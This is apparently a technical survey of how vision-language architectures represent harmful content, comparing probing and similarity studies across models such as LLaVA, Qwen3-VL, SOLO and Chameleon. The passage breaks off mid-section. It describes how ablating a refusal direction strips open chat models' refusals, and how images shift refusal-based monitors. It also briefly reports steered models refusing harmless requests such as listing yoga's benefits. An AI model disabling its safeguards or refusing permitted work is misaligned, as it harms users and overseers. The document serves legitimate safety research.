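# Early-fusion and adapter-based vision-language models: where harmful concepts are represented

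## How images enter a language model, and how researchers look for harmful concepts inside it

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, and some also produce images. Developers usually build one around a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, and can feed images into it in several ways. To make an adapter-based model, they take a language model already pretrained on text and attach an image encoder (a separate network that turns a picture into vectors) through a small projector or cross-attention layers. An early-fusion model is a single transformer, the standard architecture for language models, trained on text and image tokens together. In the strictest form of early fusion, this joint training starts from scratch.

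The difference may matter for safety. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers can find traces of harmful content in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A detector that reads those activations, called a monitor, can flag a dangerous request before the model starts answering. Researchers developed many of these methods on text-only models. If a picture of a bomb and a sentence about a bomb leave different traces, or leave traces at different depths in the model, a method that works on one may miss the other.

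### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, typically a few thousand numbers long. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at token position $i$ at the start of layer $l$, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work as

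$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention step brings in information from the current and earlier positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, so researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

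Anyone who has a model's weights can read or overwrite the residual stream between two layers. Many safety studies read it at the last token of the prompt, which is text. A text position gets information about an image only through attention, so these studies can find only what attention has carried over from the image, which may be less than the image positions contain.

### One photograph, five routes

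Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street fight and asks what is happening in it.

In LLaVA, a widely studied adapter-based model, the photograph first goes through CLIP's image encoder. CLIP is trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, so the encoder's output already partly reflects what captions mention. A projector maps that output to the width of the language model's residual stream, and the resulting visual tokens join the words in the prompt. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes these tokens as soft prompts, meaning they work as input tokens but match no entry in the vocabulary. The visual tokens may therefore encode something close to "people hitting each other" before the language model's first layer runs.

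Llama 3.2 Vision gives its language model access to images through cross-attention layers. In Meta's recipe, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), an encoder trained on 2.5 billion image–text pairs turns the image into patch vectors, and new cross-attention layers, one after every fourth layer of the language model, let the text positions draw on those vectors. The released model joins an encoder of that type to Llama 3.1, according to *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025). LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 instead insert the image as extra tokens in the prompt, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the image therefore has no positions of its own in the language model's residual stream, and a researcher looking there for a harmful concept from the image can search only the text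 positions. Meta's recipe freezes the text model's weights to protect its performance on text, so any refusal mechanism the text model had presumably survives too.

Qwen3-VL starts out like LLaVA. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a SigLIP-2 encoder processes the photograph and a two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token. The model then adds features from three levels of the encoder to the hidden states in the first three layers of the language model. The team adapted this technique from DeepStack. As *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, DeepStack's later injections carry extra high-resolution crops, whereas Qwen's carry the same grid of patches from different encoder depths. A probe at the second or third layer of Qwen3-VL therefore reads a mixture of the language model's own computation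 and features added directly from the encoder. The team first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, and then updated every weight over roughly 2.1 trillion more, which could have changed the original text model considerably.

Chameleon and Emu3 turn the image into discrete tokens. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) explains that Chameleon's learned tokenizer replaces a 512 × 512 image with 1,024 entries from a codebook of 8,192, which share a 65,536-item vocabulary with the text tokens. *Emu3* (2024) reports using 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768. Both compress the image severely, from 786 kilobytes of raw pixels to about 1.7 kilobytes in Chameleon and 7.7 in Emu3. Emu3's tokenizer learns by reconstructing images, with no captions in its loss, so the codes for the fight probably carry shapes and textures, and the transformer has to form any concept of violence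 itself. Both models predict the next token whether it belongs to a text or an image, so they can generate images as well as describe them. In Chameleon, a single token carries much of the information that passes from image to text. Discrete codes can also be aligned with language before they reach the transformer, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that VILA-U trains its vision tower to do this.

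SOLO processes the photograph least before it reaches the transformer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Single Transformer for Scalable Vision-Language Modeling*, cut it into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, flatten each into 3,072 numbers and send it through one linear map into the transformer. The transformer began as Mistral-7B, a text model, and failed to write meaningful captions without a first stage of training on labelled ImageNet pictures. Diao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Encoder-Free Vision-Language Models*, built a similar model, EVE, from the text model Vicuna-7B, but added a training loss that pulls EVE's patch features toward CLIP's. They discard the aligning module after training, so EVE runs without an encoder but still inherits some of CLIP's alignment with captions. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Scalability of Simplicity*, built a third model of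 this kind, SAIL, also from Mistral-7B. SAIL lets all patches of an image attend to one another in both directions, while SOLO and EVE let a patch attend only to earlier ones.

### What a fusion design bundles together

The distinction between adapter-based and early-fusion models therefore covers several design choices. Training can start from a text model or from scratch. A text-aligned encoder may or may not process the image first. The image tokens may be continuous vectors or discrete codes, and the model may or may not also learn to produce images. LLaVA and Emu3 differ on all of these, so if they represent harmful content differently, researchers cannot tell from that comparison alone which choice is responsible.

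*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a vision encoder combines: pretrained visual knowledge, parameters reserved for vision, and a position before the point where image and text meet. Kimi K3, for example, keeps an encoder but trains it from scratch together with the language model. Because published models also differ in data, compute and architecture, Brown and colleagues trained their own models on common data, with backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. At equal total compute, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one. Removing the encoder lowered scores on visual question answering, even when its 0.4 billion parameters were added to the backbone. Vision-only modules in the backbone's early layers worked about as well as an encoder in front. The study measured question answering and language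 skills, but not harmful content. A clean test on harmful content would also need matched models that differ in one design choice.

Studies disagree about which models are "native". An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, define three regimes. Late fusion feeds the projected output of separate encoders to a language model, mid-fusion injects encoder features into a joint multimodal backbone, and early fusion maps every modality into one shared embedding space without independent encoders. They call mid-fusion and early fusion native, and so include Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, instead classify those three families as adapted models, in which an encoder is added to a text model. Their native group consists of Qwen3.5-9B, its thinking variant, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and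 Gemma-4-31B. For Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, the native models are SOLO, EVE and SAIL, all three of which were built from text-only models. The term "early fusion" also varies. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) applies it to LLaVA, which is nearly the opposite of its usual meaning.

Newer models described as natively multimodal can still have a vision encoder. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) applies the term to the whole family, but the 31B model has a vision encoder of 550 million parameters, which was frozen during pretraining. Only the 12B model has no encoder; Google trained it from scratch with a single matrix multiplication in the encoder's place. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 trains natively on interleaved text, images and video, but it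 also has a vision encoder. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) adds that Qwen3.5 keeps one merging step at the input and drops Qwen3-VL's repeated injections. The label alone does not show whether GLM-4.1V has an encoder. At least three of the four models that Li and colleagues call native do have one, so their finding that a pattern holds across adapted and native models does not extend to encoder-free or strict early-fusion designs.

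The table sorts the main models by the choices themselves. A question mark means that the label "native" leaves the point open.

| Model | Language model starts from | Image encoder | Image tokens | Makes images | Called native by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | Vicuna or Mistral (text) | CLIP, text-aligned | continuous | no | – |
| Cambrian | a text model | CLIP and DINO combined | continuous | no | – |
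| Llama 3.2 Vision | Llama 3.1 (text) | ViT-H/14, text-aligned | continuous, via cross-attention | no | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | a text model | vision transformer | continuous | no | An and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3 (text) | SigLIP-2, text-aligned | continuous, also added in first three layers | no | An and colleagues |
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3 (text) | InternViT | continuous | no | An and colleagues |
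| Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 text decoder | SigLIP-style, text-aligned | continuous | no | – |
| Qwen3.5 | joint training on text, images, video | yes | continuous | no | Li and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B | joint training on text and images | yes, frozen | continuous | no | Li and colleagues; An and colleagues |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | ? | ? | ? | ? | Li and colleagues |
| EVE | Vicuna-7B (text) | none at run time; CLIP as training target | continuous | no | Zhu and Wu |
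| SOLO | Mistral-7B (text) | none | continuous | no | Zhu and Wu |
| SAIL | Mistral-7B (text) | none | continuous | no | Zhu and Wu |
| Gemma 4 12B | scratch | none | continuous | no | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Chameleon | scratch | none; learned tokenizer | discrete | yes | An and colleagues |
| Emu3 | scratch | none; tokenizer trained to rebuild images | discrete | yes | – |

### Probes, directions and similarity scores

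The simplest tool for finding a concept inside a model is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations. Given an activation $x$, it estimates

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. If the probe does well on examples outside its training set, a flat boundary in activation space separates harmful inputs from harmless ones.

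A second method needs no classifier. Average the activations for harmful inputs, average them for harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r^{(l)} = \mu_{\text{harmful}}^{(l)} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}^{(l)}.$$

The result is a difference-in-means vector, which gives a harmfulness direction. It becomes a tool for intervention when a researcher adds it to the residual stream, which is steering, or removes the activation's component along it, which is ablation. With $\hat r$ for the vector scaled to length one and $\alpha$ for the strength,

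$$\text{steering: } x' = x + \alpha\, r, \qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x.$$

The best-known result with these tools is from 2024 and doesn't involve images. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. They then chose the vector that best suppressed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added. Ablating that single direction at all layers and positions largely disabled refusal of harmful requests in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

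The same team also made the ablation permanent by editing the weights, and the results varied more between models. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied in 79.2% of cases. The edited Llama-2 7B complied in 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. A single direction can therefore control refusal, but the system prompt still makes a large difference.

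A later paper on images, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), uses the refusal direction in the stricter sense: the mean activation for requests the model refused minus the mean for those it accepted. Its basic steering formula is $x' = x + \alpha\,\langle x, \hat r\rangle\,\hat r$, so the change to an activation is proportional to its existing component along the direction. Setting $\alpha = -1$ turns the formula into ablation.

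Comparing text with images takes two more measures. The modality gap is the separation between the regions of activation space that text and image representations occupy. A simple way to quantify it is the distance between the two averages, $\lVert \mu_{\text{image}}^{(l)} - \mu_{\text{text}}^{(l)} \rVert$. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the shape of two sets of representations instead of their location. Put the activations for $n$ examples in the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, subtract each column's mean, and the linear version is

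$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Zhu and Wu, who apply CKA to text and image tokens layer by layer, note that rotation and uniform scaling leave it essentially unchanged.

That property is useful for comparing models but can mislead safety research. For example, a model with two-dimensional activations might store harmfulness on the first axis and some other property on the second for text, and the reverse for images. The two sets of activations would be rotated or mirrored copies of each other, so CKA would equal 1. But a probe trained on text would read only the first axis, so it would not detect harm in images. CKA also subtracts the mean of each set first, so it can equal 1 however large the modality gap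 is.

### Recognising harm, refusing, and using a feature

Research on this subject often conflates three claims. A model recognises harm, in a minimal sense, if its activations distinguish harmful from harmless inputs and this distinction holds for new examples. It refuses if it declines to answer. It uses a feature if changing that feature changes its behaviour.

A model's refusal is poor evidence that it recognized the problem with a request. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines questions that a picture cannot answer, and argues that a model may withhold an answer without having detected that the evidence is missing. Further training raised refusal rates, partly through replies that mixed refusal phrases with attempted answers. The study did not test harmful content, but the same reasoning applies.

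*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct case. Adding a blank image to a request changed how often models refused, even though the image added no harmful content. The study measured the activation at the last input token, before the answer began, along a direction that separates refused from answered requests. On text alone, this signal separated the two well, with an area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.93 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.94 in Kimi-VL. In three of five models, the blank image shifted this signal in the same direction as the refusal rate. In the other two, the signal did not reflect the change in refusal. A monitor built on such a direction could therefore give a different result because an image is present, whatever the image contains.

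The usual methods make it easy to confuse harm with refusal. Arditi and colleagues build their direction from harmful and harmless instructions, then select it for its effect on refusal. D'Incà and colleagues keep the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. Li and colleagues label their probe's training data in the same way, because a probe trained on content labels alone might learn to detect weapons and have nothing to do with refusal. But in all of these data sets, harm and refusal always or nearly always occur together. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

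To test whether a model uses the information a probe can read, researchers change the model's activations and measure the effect on its output. Li and colleagues, for example, replace a single neuron's activation with its average over safe requests and measure how much this lowers the probability that the model opens with a refusal. A probe can detect a feature even when changing it has no effect on the output, perhaps because no later computation uses it.

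### What would count as a yes

The first question is whether the fusion design changes how far into the network harmful content becomes readable. Evidence that it does would be a consistent difference between designs in the layer, as a fraction of the total, at which a probe's accuracy on new examples levels off. With the same images and token positions, that difference would have to exceed the spread among models of one design. An adapter-based model can appear to represent harmful content earlier merely because the layer count starts after its image encoder. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists 32 encoder layers for Qwen2.5-VL, 27 for Gemma 3 and 24 for InternVL3.5. By layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL's language model, the street fight image has therefore been through 37 layers, compared with five by the same layer of SOLO.

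A harmful concept is, for practical purposes, represented linearly if a linear probe detects it about as well as a more flexible classifier does and keeps working on harmful material from other data sets. Intervention provides stronger evidence if moving activations along the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Fusion design matters here only if one family of models passes these tests more clearly than the other.

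Modality-invariance, the most demanding of the three, means that the representation is the same whether the content arrives as text or as an image. In the strict sense, it holds only if a probe trained on harmful text, with its threshold unchanged, classifies harmful images about as well as a probe trained on images does, and a probe trained on images transfers equally well to text. A probe that transfers only after re-centring, which subtracts the average activation for neutral images, supports the weaker claim that the two modalities share a direction but not a location. For steering, a vector computed from text should have the same effect when the harmful content is in an image. High CKA would not establish any of this. Success on pictures of harmful sentences would not either, because a model can pass by reading the words without recognising anything harmful in a scene.

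## Six models compared layer by layer: when text and image representations change

Zhu and Wu tracked text and image representations through the 32 layers of six open models. Three are adapter-based: the Vicuna and Mistral versions of LLaVA-NeXT, and Cambrian, whose second encoder, DINO, was trained on images without captions. The other three, SOLO, EVE and SAIL, have no image encoder. Zhu and Wu call the two groups "concatenation" and "native" models, but "native" is a loose label because all six models had finished text pretraining before they processed any images. At best, the comparison isolates the effect of having an image encoder, so it can't show what happens in a model trained on both text and images from scratch.

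Each encoder-free model has a LLaVA-NeXT counterpart from the same family of text models (Vicuna for EVE, Mistral for SOLO and SAIL), so the choice of text model probably doesn't explain a difference between the groups. But the models differ in many other ways, even within a group. Lei and colleagues list 33 million pretraining samples for EVE, 43.7 million for SOLO and 600 million for SAIL. When they trained classifiers on the frozen models' features, accuracy on ImageNet was 42% for EVE, 59% for SOLO and 85% for SAIL. Zhu and Wu say that a perfectly controlled comparison is not feasible with such models, so they rely on three models per group and several measurements that agree.

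### Which representation changes first

The inputs were 10,000 image–text pairs from COCO (captioned everyday photographs), VQA (questions about photographs) and MMMU (university-level questions with figures). To compute similarity scores, Zhu and Wu averaged the activations over all image positions and over all text positions, giving one image vector and one text vector per pair at each layer.

The first measure is CKA between the text and image representations, which is high when pairs with similar image activations also have similar text activations. In the adapter-based models, this score starts relatively high, falls in the middle layers and then recovers. Cambrian, for example, scores 0.43 at layer 1, 0.34 at layer 15 and 0.74 at layer 30. In the encoder-free models, the score starts to change earlier.

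A falling score doesn't reveal which side moved, so Zhu and Wu also compared each modality with its own starting state:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\big(H_V^{(0)}, H_V^{(l)}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{CKA}\big(H_T^{(0)}, H_T^{(l)}\big),$$

where $H_V^{(l)}$ holds the image vectors at layer $l$ and $H_T^{(l)}$ the text vectors. A value near 1 means that the layers so far have barely changed how the examples relate to one another. In the adapter-based models, text changes early and settles in the middle layers, while images stay close to their starting state and change later. In the encoder-free models, images move away from their starting state much sooner. Their text curves differ from model to model; SOLO's drops sharply and then recovers. Zhu and Wu describe the first pattern as "text-first, vision-later" and the second as earlier co-adaptation of the two modalities, though they add that the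 curves don't show the modalities changing in step.

The next measurement concerns how image positions distribute their attention over the text. Let $p_j$ be the share of that attention that goes to text token $j$, out of $N$ tokens. The normalised entropy is

$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log p_j ,$$

which is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if it spreads evenly. Over layers 8 to 15, the median was between 0.046 and 0.192 in the adapter-based models, 0.301 in SOLO and 0.497 in EVE. For a text of 50 tokens, that is like spreading attention evenly over one or two tokens in the adapter-based models, three in SOLO and seven in EVE. SAIL scores zero because its attention scheme treats image patches differently.

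This is weak evidence for a difference between families. SOLO is closer to the most diffuse adapter-based model than to EVE. Also, in a model with causal attention, an image token can attend only to text that comes before it, so the score depends on where the prompt puts the image. The total amount of attention between modalities didn't separate the families. Image positions gave far more of their attention to text than text positions gave to images, by 0.605 in Cambrian and 0.571 in EVE.

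Zhu and Wu's last measurement, intrinsic dimensionality, counts how many independent directions the representations really use. Rank the directions from most variance to least, and write $\lambda_i$ for the variance along the $i$-th of all $d$ directions. The intrinsic dimensionality is then the smallest $k$ for which

$$\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_k \;\ge\; \tau\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d) .$$

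At $\tau = 0.7$, the count is the number of directions needed to cover 70% of the variance. Cambrian's image representations stay compact through the early layers and expand around the middle of the network, while EVE's expand from early on. Thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8 gave the same trends.

### Masking words and adding noise

Zhu and Wu then intervened on the models in two tests. In one, they masked the few text tokens where attention was most concentrated and measured F1 on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present in a picture. In the other, they added Gaussian noise to the hidden states of early layers (0 to 7) or late layers (16 to 32) and measured accuracy on MMBench, a general test of visual question answering.

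| Model | Encoder | POPE | POPE, words masked | MMBench | MMBench, early noise | MMBench, late noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | yes | 87.5 | 44.6 | 66.5 | 53.1 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | yes | 86.4 | 39.9 | 66.5 | 53.4 | 47.0 |
| Cambrian | yes | 86.4 | 36.3 | 75.9 | 67.0 | 58.0 |
| SOLO | no | 78.6 | 43.8 | 67.7 | 43.6 | 56.8 |
| EVE | no | 85.0 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 29.9 | 38.6 |
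| SAIL | no | – | – | 70.1 | 49.5 | 58.6 |

The noise test separates the two types of model more clearly than any other result in the study. Late noise lowers scores more in all three adapter-based models, while early noise lowers them more in all three encoder-free models. The unperturbed MMBench scores for Cambrian, SOLO, EVE and SAIL match those in Lei and colleagues' comparison table to the decimal, and that table takes most of its scores from other papers. If Zhu and Wu copied these scores, the size of each drop partly reflects a difference in test set-up. This would not affect the comparison between early and late noise, which doesn't use the unperturbed scores.

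The masking result is harder to interpret. POPE has equal numbers of yes and no answers, so a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7, and every masked model scored lower. Masking may simply have disrupted how the models answer, and Zhu and Wu report no control in which they mask the same number of randomly chosen words. The larger drops in adapter-based models would also follow almost automatically from their lower entropy, because when attention is concentrated on a few tokens, masking those tokens removes more of it.

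Late noise may not be damaging visual processing either. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026) masked the image tokens of seven multimodal models one layer at a time. Accuracy fell sharply with masking in shallow layers but stayed stable with masking beyond layers 18 to 20. If LLaVA-NeXT behaves the same way, noise in its last dozen layers probably hurts because it corrupts the text positions where the model forms its answer. The late band also covers 17 layer indices and the early band only eight, which may make late noise more harmful in any model. The encoder-free models are more sensitive to early noise despite this imbalance, which makes their half of the result the stronger one.

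### Early change can be perception instead of fusion

Zhu and Wu interpret early change in the encoder-free models as early fusion with text, but a simpler explanation is that the layer count starts after the encoder. SOLO therefore has to turn edges and textures into objects within the counted layers, while CLIP has already done this for LLaVA-NeXT. Text begins as raw word vectors in every model, so it also has to change early. On this account, "text-first, vision-later" mostly reflects where the count begins.

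Ogata and Nakashima (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*. For 40 images of each of 31 concepts, they averaged the activations over the image positions and trained a linear probe at every layer to identify the concept. In the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B, probe accuracy rose from 8.4% at layer 0 to 95.5% at layer 21. In EVEv2, the successor to the EVE that Zhu and Wu tested, it rose from 23.5% to 92.6% at layer 23. In the models with encoders, accuracy started high: it was 94.2% at layer 0 in Qwen3-VL, and LLaVA-1.5 showed the same pattern. The early layers of the encoder-free models most resembled the early layers of DINOv2, a vision-only encoder, while layer 0 of Qwen3-VL most resembled DINOv2's layer 19.

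In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether text influences image representations in these early layers. They gave Gemma 4 12B the same 797 photographs with a matching caption, with mismatched captions and with no caption. The text comes before the image, so it could have affected the image tokens from the first layer, but it had little effect in the early layers. CKA between the image representations with and without a caption stayed close to 1 until layer 12 of 48 and then fell quickly.

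The same team then processed text, image and audio separately up to a chosen layer and merged them there. On questions that require both the image and the audio, Gemma 4 12B's accuracy stayed near its normal 40.4% when the merge came at or before layer 12, but declined with later merges, eventually to the chance level of 25%. The model can therefore combine its inputs from layer 1 but gains nothing on this task by doing so before layer 12. Inkling-Small, the other encoder-free model in the study, also lost accuracy when the merge came after layer 12, yet the representations of its image and audio tokens barely changed with context. The boundary tokens between the modalities did change, but Zhu and Wu's method would leave them out because it masks special tokens.

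SOLO, EVE and SAIL, which Harwath and colleagues did not test, may still fuse text and images early. But these findings make an early change in CKA poor evidence of fusion. The damage that Zhu and Wu observed from early noise is also poor evidence, because the noise would cause the same damage if it only disrupted a built-in encoder.

"Vision-later" also needs qualifying, because the early layers of an adapter-based model can do useful visual processing even where CKA with the starting state is high. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested how well the image tokens' value vectors, the content that attention passes along, could separate objects from their background in a model with an encoder. Performance improved gradually from layer 1 of the language model, peaked at layers 14 and 15, and then fell steeply.

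### Two models with encoders, two different patterns

In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) found opposite patterns in two adapter-based models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. This suggests that the fusion design does not determine the depth at which text and images come together.

Their method, LENS, divides the activations at one layer into 8,192 clusters. It models an activation in cluster $k$ as

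$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon ,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the cluster's centre, $W_k z$ is movement along ten directions specific to that cluster and $\epsilon$ is noise. The activations came from captioned web images, with up to ten image positions and equally many text positions from each pair, so that image tokens did not swamp the text. Kachko and colleagues assigned each activation to its most probable cluster. They called a cluster mixed if neither text nor images supplied 80% or more of its members.

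| Mixed clusters out of 8,192 | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Deepest layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | 0 (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (36 layers) | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

In LLaVA, text and image representations start out separate and mix increasingly toward the output. In Qwen3-VL, mixing is highest at the earliest layer measured, drops by more than half by the middle and rises slightly later. Both patterns held at purity thresholds between 70% and 90%, and LLaVA's also held when the number of clusters and directions changed. The curves are coarse because only three layers were measured per model, and the last column compares LLaVA at about 90% of its depth with Qwen3-VL at 75%. That mismatch doesn't affect the difference at the first layer measured, where LLaVA scores 0 and Qwen3-VL scores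 464.

Kachko and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-VL mixes early because it adds encoder features to its first three layers. This is plausible but untested, and the two models also differ in encoder, training data and how far training changed the original text model. A version of Qwen3-VL without those additions would test this explanation.

Adapter-based models also differ on other measurements. *MaLoRA* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the attention keys of image and text tokens, the vectors that determine how much attention a token receives, at the first decoder layer. The distance between the two distributions, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, was 0.94 to 0.95 in LLaVA-1.5, 0.76 in Qwen3-VL and 0.57 to 0.71 in Qwen2.5-VL. But measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, it was largest in Qwen2.5-VL. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) looked for directions that respond selectively to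 one kind of object. In Gemma and LLaVA, the share of these directions fell toward the middle layers and rose again in deeper ones, but in Qwen it stayed low.

The depth of fusion therefore varies widely among adapter-based models, so the label "adapter-based" is too coarse to predict where a model will combine text and image information. Zhu and Wu's three adapter-based models follow the same pattern, but two of them are versions of LLaVA-NeXT, and none adds image features at several layers as Qwen3-VL does.

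A concept can be easy to read from a model's image representations even when it is represented in a different region from the same concept in text. In Ogata and Nakashima's probes, a linear classifier could identify the object in an image from layer 0 of both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, even though the two models differ sharply in their mixed clusters. Kachko and colleagues found that more than 94% of clusters in each model belong mainly to one modality at every layer they measured.

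A concept can cross between modalities even when text and image representations occupy separate regions. At layer 8 of LLaVA, where no cluster was mixed, Kachko and colleagues moved image activations toward the centre of a text-dominated cluster, and the model's output shifted to that cluster's topic. At the best steering strength for each concept, the median score for relevance and fluency was 1.24 out of 2 for text-dominated clusters and 1.31 for image-dominated ones. A difference-in-means vector, the usual tool in safety research, scored only 0.09 for image-dominated clusters.

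### How far this carries over to harmful content

Neither Zhu and Wu nor Kachko and colleagues used harmful inputs, and the latter list safety-relevant concepts as future work. Any conclusion about harm from these studies is an inference from results on objects, captions and exam questions.

CKA is especially weak evidence about where representations of harmfulness change. The score weights each direction in activation space by roughly the square of its variance, so a direction with a twentieth of the leading direction's variance counts about 1/400 as much. Harmfulness barely varies in a collection of everyday photographs, so a harmfulness direction could appear, rotate or vanish between two layers without changing Zhu and Wu's curves. Averaging over all image positions makes this worse, since a knife in one corner of a picture affects only a few patches. Repeating the analysis on a small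 set of harmful images would be unreliable too, because small samples inflate the score. In Zhu and Wu's own check on Cambrian, samples of 500 pairs gave scores 8.6% higher at layer 1 and 12.6% higher at layer 15 than samples of 5,000.

The probing results apply better to harmful concepts, at least when the harm is visible in the image. If a probe can identify a cow or a siren from a model's activations at a given layer, a probe could probably identify a gun there too. A monitor that reads activations at image positions could then work from the first layer of LLaVA's or Qwen3-VL's language model, but only from around the middle of Gemma 4 12B. Most of that difference disappears when the vision encoder's layers are counted too, because LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder has 24 layers and probe accuracy in Gemma peaks at layer 21. Recognising violence or abuse may take more computation than naming an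 object, so these layer estimates are more likely to be too early than too late.

Some harm arises only from the combination of image and text. A photograph of household chemicals and the question "How do I mix these?" are each harmless, but together they may not be. No layer can represent that danger until the model has combined information from both inputs. Harwath and colleagues' merging test suggests that Gemma 4 12B does little useful combining before layer 12. LENS doesn't give a comparable depth for adapter-based models, because clusters containing both image and text tokens show that the tokens have similar activations, not that information has passed between them.

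Better-controlled comparisons are possible, despite Zhu and Wu's pessimism. Lei and colleagues trained SAIL alongside an adapter-based twin that had the same starting language model, image–text data and number of image tokens, but added a SigLIP encoder. SAIL's output tokens attended more to the image at every layer, by 43.5% at layer 14 and 41.2% at layer 31, so the encoder changes at least one aspect of how the modalities interact. Some of the matched models that Brown and colleagues trained also started from a pretrained language model. Running probes for harmful content at every layer of such a pair would directly measure how the encoder affects the representation of that content.

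## Chameleon and Emu3: text and images kept apart, with one token carrying the image

Every encoder-free model in Zhu and Wu's comparison began as a text model, but Chameleon and Emu3 trained on text and images together from the start, so they come closest to strict early fusion. Even so, *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) found that the representations of text and images stay further apart in Chameleon and Emu3 than in models built on a pretrained text model, and that much of the image information that reaches the text passes through a single token.

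Serra and colleagues call a model "native" only if it is trained from scratch on both text and images, uses neither a pretrained language model nor a text-aligned encoder, and generates both text and images. They compared Emu3 and two sizes of Chameleon with four models that start from a pretrained text model. Two of these, LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral, produce only text, while Janus and VILA-U also generate images. Emu3's developers had released separate versions for generating and for understanding images, so Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the generation version on about 187,500 examples to do both, and their Emu3 results are for this fine-tuned version. All the inputs were everyday photographs or pictures of animals, so any conclusion about harmful content is an inference.

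### Separate regions at every layer

The first test used 10,000 photographs with captions. At each layer, Serra and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between image and text vectors,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In both Chameleon models, the median stayed below 0.10 from the first layer to the last. In Emu3 it started at about 0.2 and fell to 0 in the last layers. LLaVA also started at about 0.2 but rose to 0.5, and Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U showed the same upward trend.

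A second test grouped the vectors into clusters and asked how well a vector's cluster predicts its modality. With $M$ for the modality, $K$ for the cluster and $H$ for entropy, the homogeneity score is

$$h = 1 - \frac{H(M \mid K)}{H(M)} .$$

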